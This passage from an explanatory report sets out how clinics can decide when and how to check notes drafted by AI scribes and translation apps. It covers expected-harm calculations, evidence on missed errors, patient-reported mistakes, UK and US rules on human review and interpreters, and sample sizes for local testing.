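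A second visit is noisy, and the clinician changes the dose of a blood thinner while the patient's daughter interprets. A mistake could cause a serious bleed, so $H$ is 1,000 minutes. The software has a 10% chance of getting something important wrong in the English speech, and the daughter has a 15% chance of misinterpreting or leaving out something important.

| Check | Errors it could find | $p$ | $d$ | Harm prevented | Cost |
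|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads the note | Software errors | 10% | 50% | 50 min | 2 min |
| Clinician then replays the recording | Software errors missed in reading | 5% | 60% | 30 min | 10 min |
| Clinician reads or replays | Interpreting errors | 15% | 0% | 0 min | 2–10 min |
| Qualified interpreter replaces the daughter | Interpreting errors | 15% | 80% | 120 min | 15 min |

Replaying is now worthwhile. So is using the interpreter, even though we count the fee and the longer visit together as 15 minutes. The clinician doesn't know the patient's language, so can't find the daughter's errors by reading or listening.

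A check can pass this test and still leave the note unsafe, so whether to use the scribe at all needs a separate calculation:

$$B > C + (p_{\text{left}} - p_{\text{own}}) \times H$$

$B$ is the time the scribe saves before anyone checks its draft, $p_{\text{left}}$ is the chance that a consequential error remains after checking, and $p_{\text{own}}$ is the chance of such an error in a note the clinician writes without the scribe. Hassey and Gooch (2026) report in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* that an NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters found savings of two to three minutes per consultation. Suppose $B$ is 2.5 minutes. In the quiet visit, if the checked draft and the clinician's own note each have a 1% chance of a consequential error, the scribe is worth using because it saves 2.5 minutes and its draft takes one minute to read.

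In the noisy visit, reading the scribe's note leaves a 5% chance of a software error. If the clinician's own note would have a 2% chance of an error, using the scribe adds 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 minutes of expected harm. Replaying the recording lowers the risk to 2% but takes far longer than the scribe saves, so the clinician should switch the scribe off and write the note. The note would still include the daughter's errors.

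The least certain number in this calculation is $p_{\text{own}}$. Clinicians' own notes also contain errors, so a clinic that compares a scribe with a perfect note will switch the scribe off too often.

### Matching the check to the error

A person can catch an error only if they know, or can find out, what the note should have contained.

| Error | Who can catch it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
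| Wrong dose of a drug the clinician has just prescribed | The clinician | The draft, while the visit is fresh |
| Wrong dose of a drug the patient already takes | The patient, or a pharmacist | The packet or the prescription record |
| A symptom or an answer missing from the note | The patient or the clinician | A good memory, or the recording |
| A relative's illness recorded as the patient's | The patient or the clinician | The draft |
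| Speech misheard or mistranslated in a language the clinician doesn't know | A qualified interpreter or bilingual colleague | To be present, or the recording |
| More errors for patients with one accent | Someone who audits many notes | Notes and recordings, sorted by patient group |

Reading the draft takes little effort and works best for checking what the clinician decided or did, such as a prescription or an examination. It works less well for what the patient said, because the clinician has to remember it. A colleague who signs the note later has no memory of the visit and can notice only what looks odd.

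A clinician who replays the audio doesn't have to rely on memory, and can save time by replaying only the passage about a drug or dose. But noise that made the software miss a word may make the clinician miss it too, and replaying is impossible if the supplier has deleted the audio. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask how long the product keeps audio and transcripts for review and audit.

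Repeating facts back to the patient finds errors while the patient can still correct them. The clinician might say, "So you take 15 milligrams, once a day." Tran and colleagues recommended something similar for short answers. But this only checks what the clinician heard. A clinician who heard "fifteen" correctly will repeat it even if the scribe has written "50". To catch the scribe's error, the clinician needs to read the figure from the draft or look at the draft afterwards.

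With a translation app, repeating a number back to the patient can work well. If the app turned "sesenta" (sixty) into "seventy", the clinician would ask about seventy milligrams, and the patient would hear "setenta" and could correct it. The method fails if the app makes a matching mistake on the way back. For example, if it confuses two drugs in both directions, the clinician sees the wrong name, but the patient hears the right one and agrees.

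A qualified interpreter takes over the translation but doesn't check the scribe's note. When Rabotin and colleagues tested two scribes, most of the interpreter's errors about what the patient had said ended up in the notes, and the clinician would have had no way to see them. Only someone who knows both languages and has the recording can check such a note against what the patient said.

### How well people find the errors

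Reviewers are often short of time, and a well-written draft gives them little reason to slow down. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes, among the risks of ambient scribes. Omissions are even harder for reviewers to notice than errors in the text.

The best way to measure $d$ would be to have clinicians review drafts with known errors at their normal speed. Two studies of related tasks suggest that people miss many errors. In a 2025 study by Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, people correcting Whisper's transcripts left more than half of the word errors in place, even with the audio playing. Many of those errors were probably harmless, and the participants were not clinicians reviewing their own visits.

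In the staged 2023 test of Google Translate by Brandenberger and colleagues, speakers could repeat a passage if they saw a mistake. The published percentages make it possible to work out how many of the faulty passages nobody caught:

| Language | Passages wrong at first (of 109) | Still wrong, and nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Spanish | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| Urdu | 22 | 11 (50%) |
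| Arabic | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Mandarin | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| All | 89 | 34 (38%) |

These participants were looking for errors, yet they missed more than a third of the faulty passages. The numbers for each language are small, but the gap between French and Mandarin suggests that a clinic shouldn't assume the same $d$ for every language.

In August 2025, *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs), of whom 141 used an AI scribe, mostly Heidi Health. Of those users, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Yet 55% rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. The survey covers only errors that GPs noticed, so it can't measure the share they missed.

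Clinicians may also get worse at reviewing notes as they write less. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* summarises a review suggesting that scribes may lead to deskilling and reduce opportunities to learn clinical reasoning. Hassey and Gooch argue that some clinical thinking happens while the doctor writes the note. If they are right, a clinician who only reads drafts may become less likely to notice that a finding doesn't fit. Nobody has yet shown that writing less lowers the share of errors clinicians catch.

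### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes find errors that the clinician missed. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told their local branches about mistakes in their records. It published the results on 16 July 2026 in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which draws on a YouGov survey of 4,039 adults in April and stories sent in by another 44 people.

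One of them, a healthcare professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but described the experience as very traumatising. Another person, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes in the NHS app that didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. Healthwatch says it heard several accounts of patients noticing errors that a professional had missed.

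Newspapers reported further cases at the end of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a patient whose record showed demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe left out "null". Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A clinician could have caught the first error by checking the test result and the second by remembering the conversation.

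The stories show that such errors can survive review, but not how often, because people with a bad experience are more likely to write in. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes' notes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than those clinicians write themselves.

Patients are an unreliable last check. In the poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe in use, though many of those appointments probably had no scribe. A patient who doesn't know about the software has no particular reason to look for its mistakes, and some patients can't read the record or can't read English.

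Most people wanted a professional to check the scribe's work. In the poll, 69% said that a clear commitment to check its accuracy would make them more comfortable, and 81% wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. While 48% were comfortable with a scribe during a routine health check, only 28% were comfortable with one during a visit about mental health, and 23% during a visit about domestic abuse. If a patient withholds something because of the microphone, reviewing the note cannot reveal the omission. Healthwatch recommends that clinicians switch the scribe off for sensitive topics when a patient asks.

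### Reviewing every note or only the risky ones

The main argument for reviewing every note is that nobody can reliably pick out the safe ones in advance. Even in a quiet room, the best system tested by O'Kane and colleagues made a clinically significant error in 30% of transcripts. Scribes tested by Fox and colleagues also added physical examinations that never happened to notes of telephone consultations. A clinic that skipped review whenever the sound was good would miss errors like these. Reviewing every note also makes clear who is responsible for it.

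One argument for directing review by risk is that a clinician who must check twenty notes with equal care after a long day may check them all badly. Another is that errors seem to cluster. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, GPs reported that errors were most frequent in consultations with several people (38%), those with complex histories (35%) and those not in English (31%). These are impressions rather than counts of errors per visit, but they agree with the tests of overlapping talk and mixed languages.

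In another invented example, a clinician has 40 minutes to review 20 notes. Sixteen come from quiet visits, each with a 2% chance of a consequential error, and four come from difficult visits, each with a 20% chance. On average, the 20 notes contain 1.12 such errors. Suppose the clinician finds 40% of them by spending one minute per note, 50% by spending two minutes, and 80% by spending six minutes and listening to some of the audio.

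| Use of the 40 minutes | Errors found in quiet visits | Errors found in difficult visits | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes for every note | 0.16 | 0.40 | 50% |
| One minute for quiet visits, six for difficult ones | 0.13 | 0.64 | 69% |

The second plan finds more errors in the same time but misses slightly more in the quiet visits. Because it still includes reading every note, the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The evidence supports reading every draft and using risk to decide where to do the more time-consuming checks.

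The signs of high risk should be ones that staff can notice without the software's confidence scores. Examples are a new drug, a changed dose, a third person in the room, an interpreter, a second language, a television or a patient who is hard to hear. Staff can act on several of these before the recording starts, for example by moving the microphone or closing a door, which lowers $p$ and leaves fewer errors to catch in review.

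### What the rules require in England

NHS England's guidance, now in its third version, tells organisations that adopt scribes to ensure that users review and approve every output before acting on it. Its separate information governance guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited on 7 May 2026, makes users responsible for checking notes and letters before adding them to the record. Staff must also tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session so that they can object, but NHS England doesn't require explicit consent.

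Under NHS England's adoption guidance, organisations' responsibilities go beyond individual notes. They should audit their clinical documentation, and collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They should also confirm that the product works well for people with different accents, and teach staff that the microphone's position affects the results. NHS England warns that performance may also vary for people who have speech impairments or who speak English as a second language. The guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how many notes to audit.

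A national registry lists suppliers, who certify themselves. NHS England checks that their submissions are complete but doesn't endorse any supplier, so being listed isn't evidence that a scribe works in a particular clinic.

*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026 by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Great Britain, sets out when a scribe counts as a medical device. A scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters, or suggest billing and record codes for conditions that somebody named. In each case, a clinician reviews the output. A scribe becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, if its maker advertises it as guiding them, or if it saves its own notes, decides on follow-up tests and orders them without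 a clinician.

Under the MHRA's position, medical device rules don't apply to an ordinary summarising scribe, so the main safeguard is the clinician who reviews and signs the note. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates object that this relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

NHS England's guidance doesn't fully match the MHRA's. Its appendix still describes software that summarises with generative AI as likely to qualify as a medical device, while the MHRA's second example is a summarising scribe that does not. The MHRA decides which products it regulates, so its more specific guidance better reflects the current position. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from the two bodies to hospital and regional leaders, confirms the MHRA's reading. It also tells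 boards to make sure that users validate the output before relying on it for patient care, and that staff know how to report incidents.

These arrangements may change. An independent commission on AI regulation in healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its chairs wrote in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that patients and the public had consistently stressed human oversight. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Accepting them does not by itself change the medical device regulations.

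England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals. It found that adoption was outpacing understanding of the safety implications, and doubted that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents were mature enough, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026). A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a scribe is safe.

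### The US rule on machine translation

In the United States, the clearest requirement for a human check concerns translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes, including those that receive money from the Department of Health and Human Services. The regulation on language, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions with a drug dose would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

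The regulation requires the provider to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a spoken conversation requires interpretation. Patients may decline the interpreter, but offering only an app wouldn't meet that duty, however good the app's average rating. The requirement for human review refers to "text" and "source documents", which fits a leaflet better than live speech. But Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that HHS's proposed rule defined machine translation as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output. The wording doesn't settle whether an English note that a scribe drafts from Spanish speech counts as machine translation.

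Relatives may interpret in only two situations. In an emergency that threatens somebody's safety, an adult relative can interpret temporarily, until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms what the relative said. A child may interpret only in such an emergency. An adult relative may also interpret if the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present, the relative agrees, the provider documents the arrangement, and it is appropriate in the circumstances. In the invented visit about the blood thinner, a US clinic covered by the regulation could not use the daughter as an interpreter just because she was there.

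The language requirements were still in the regulation on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, but that decision concerned gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. A later change could matter more for enforcement. According to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS has stopped using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to find discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law. As written, the duties to offer interpreters and review translations don't depend on that test, but they protect patients only if someone enforces them.

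### Testing a system in the clinic that will use it

A clinic can't get the value of $p$ for its own patients from any of these rules, or from published error rates, which come from other rooms, speakers and versions of the software. Stanciuc counted 27 different scribes in use across the NHS in England, so the same patient could also get different results from one service to the next.

A local test starts with recordings of consenting patients or of staged visits that resemble real ones. Reviewers compare each finished note with the recording and count consequential errors, using a definition they agreed on beforehand. They shouldn't use the scribe's own transcript as the reference, because it may contain the same mistake as the note. For visits in another language, at least one reviewer must know that language well. Reviewers should break down the results by accent, language and room, since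 an overall average can hide differences between them.

The number of notes needed is larger than many clinics might expect. Suppose that 10% of notes for the main patient group contain a consequential error, and the clinic wants to know whether the rate for patients with another accent is as high as 20%. A standard formula gives the number of notes per group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

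Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To detect a smaller gap, between 10% and 15%, the clinic would need about 680 notes per group. With only 20 notes per group, it would have roughly a one in seven chance of detecting even the doubled error rate, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the error rates are the same. Draper and colleagues had about five notes for each accent in each role.

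The formula assumes that every note is independent, but notes from one clinician share a voice, a room and a way of running the visit. If each clinician supplies $m$ notes and $\rho$ measures how alike those notes are, the clinic needs to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten notes per clinician and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the required sample rises from 196 notes to about 370. A sample with more clinicians and patients, and fewer notes from each, would be better.

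Most clinics can't test every combination. Four accents, three languages and three rooms make 36 combinations, or more than 7,000 notes at 196 each. Rooms are the easiest to test separately, because staff can play the same staged visits through loudspeakers in a quiet room and a busy one. Suppose they play 60 visits in both rooms, and only the note from the busy room has a consequential error in 12 visits, while only the note from the quiet room does in two. If the room made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Sixty pairs can reveal a large effect, though loudspeakers don't reproduce how people move or raise their voices.

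Rare but severe errors need extra caution because a small review can miss them. If reviewers find no dangerous drug errors in 50 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of notes. For a language with few patients a year, a clinic may never collect enough notes. Until the clinic has better evidence, treating those visits as high risk would be safer than assuming they resemble the average visit.

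The same test can measure whether review works. Staff put known errors into practice drafts, outside the live record, and clinicians review them in the usual time. If they find 60 of 100 errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Including wrong doses, missing symptoms and invented findings would show which kinds of error clinicians miss, and the clinic could then use its own values of $d$ in the decision rule.

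A supplier can change the model after the clinic has tested it. In a joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell organisations to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A clinic can run each new version on the same set of test recordings. It can also audit recent notes regularly to look for problems that the recordings don't cover. Members of the public want such audits and spot checks, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds*.

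The clinic should decide before the test what results would trigger a change. For example, it might require clinicians to replay every medication change if the error rate for a group passes 10%, and switch the scribe off for that group's visits if it passes 20%. Switching it off may deny those patients any benefits it brings, such as more of the clinician's attention, so the clinic also needs to press the supplier for a fix and test again. NHS England also warns that some groups of patients may hesitate to seek care because they object to the scribe, which an audit of notes would not reveal.
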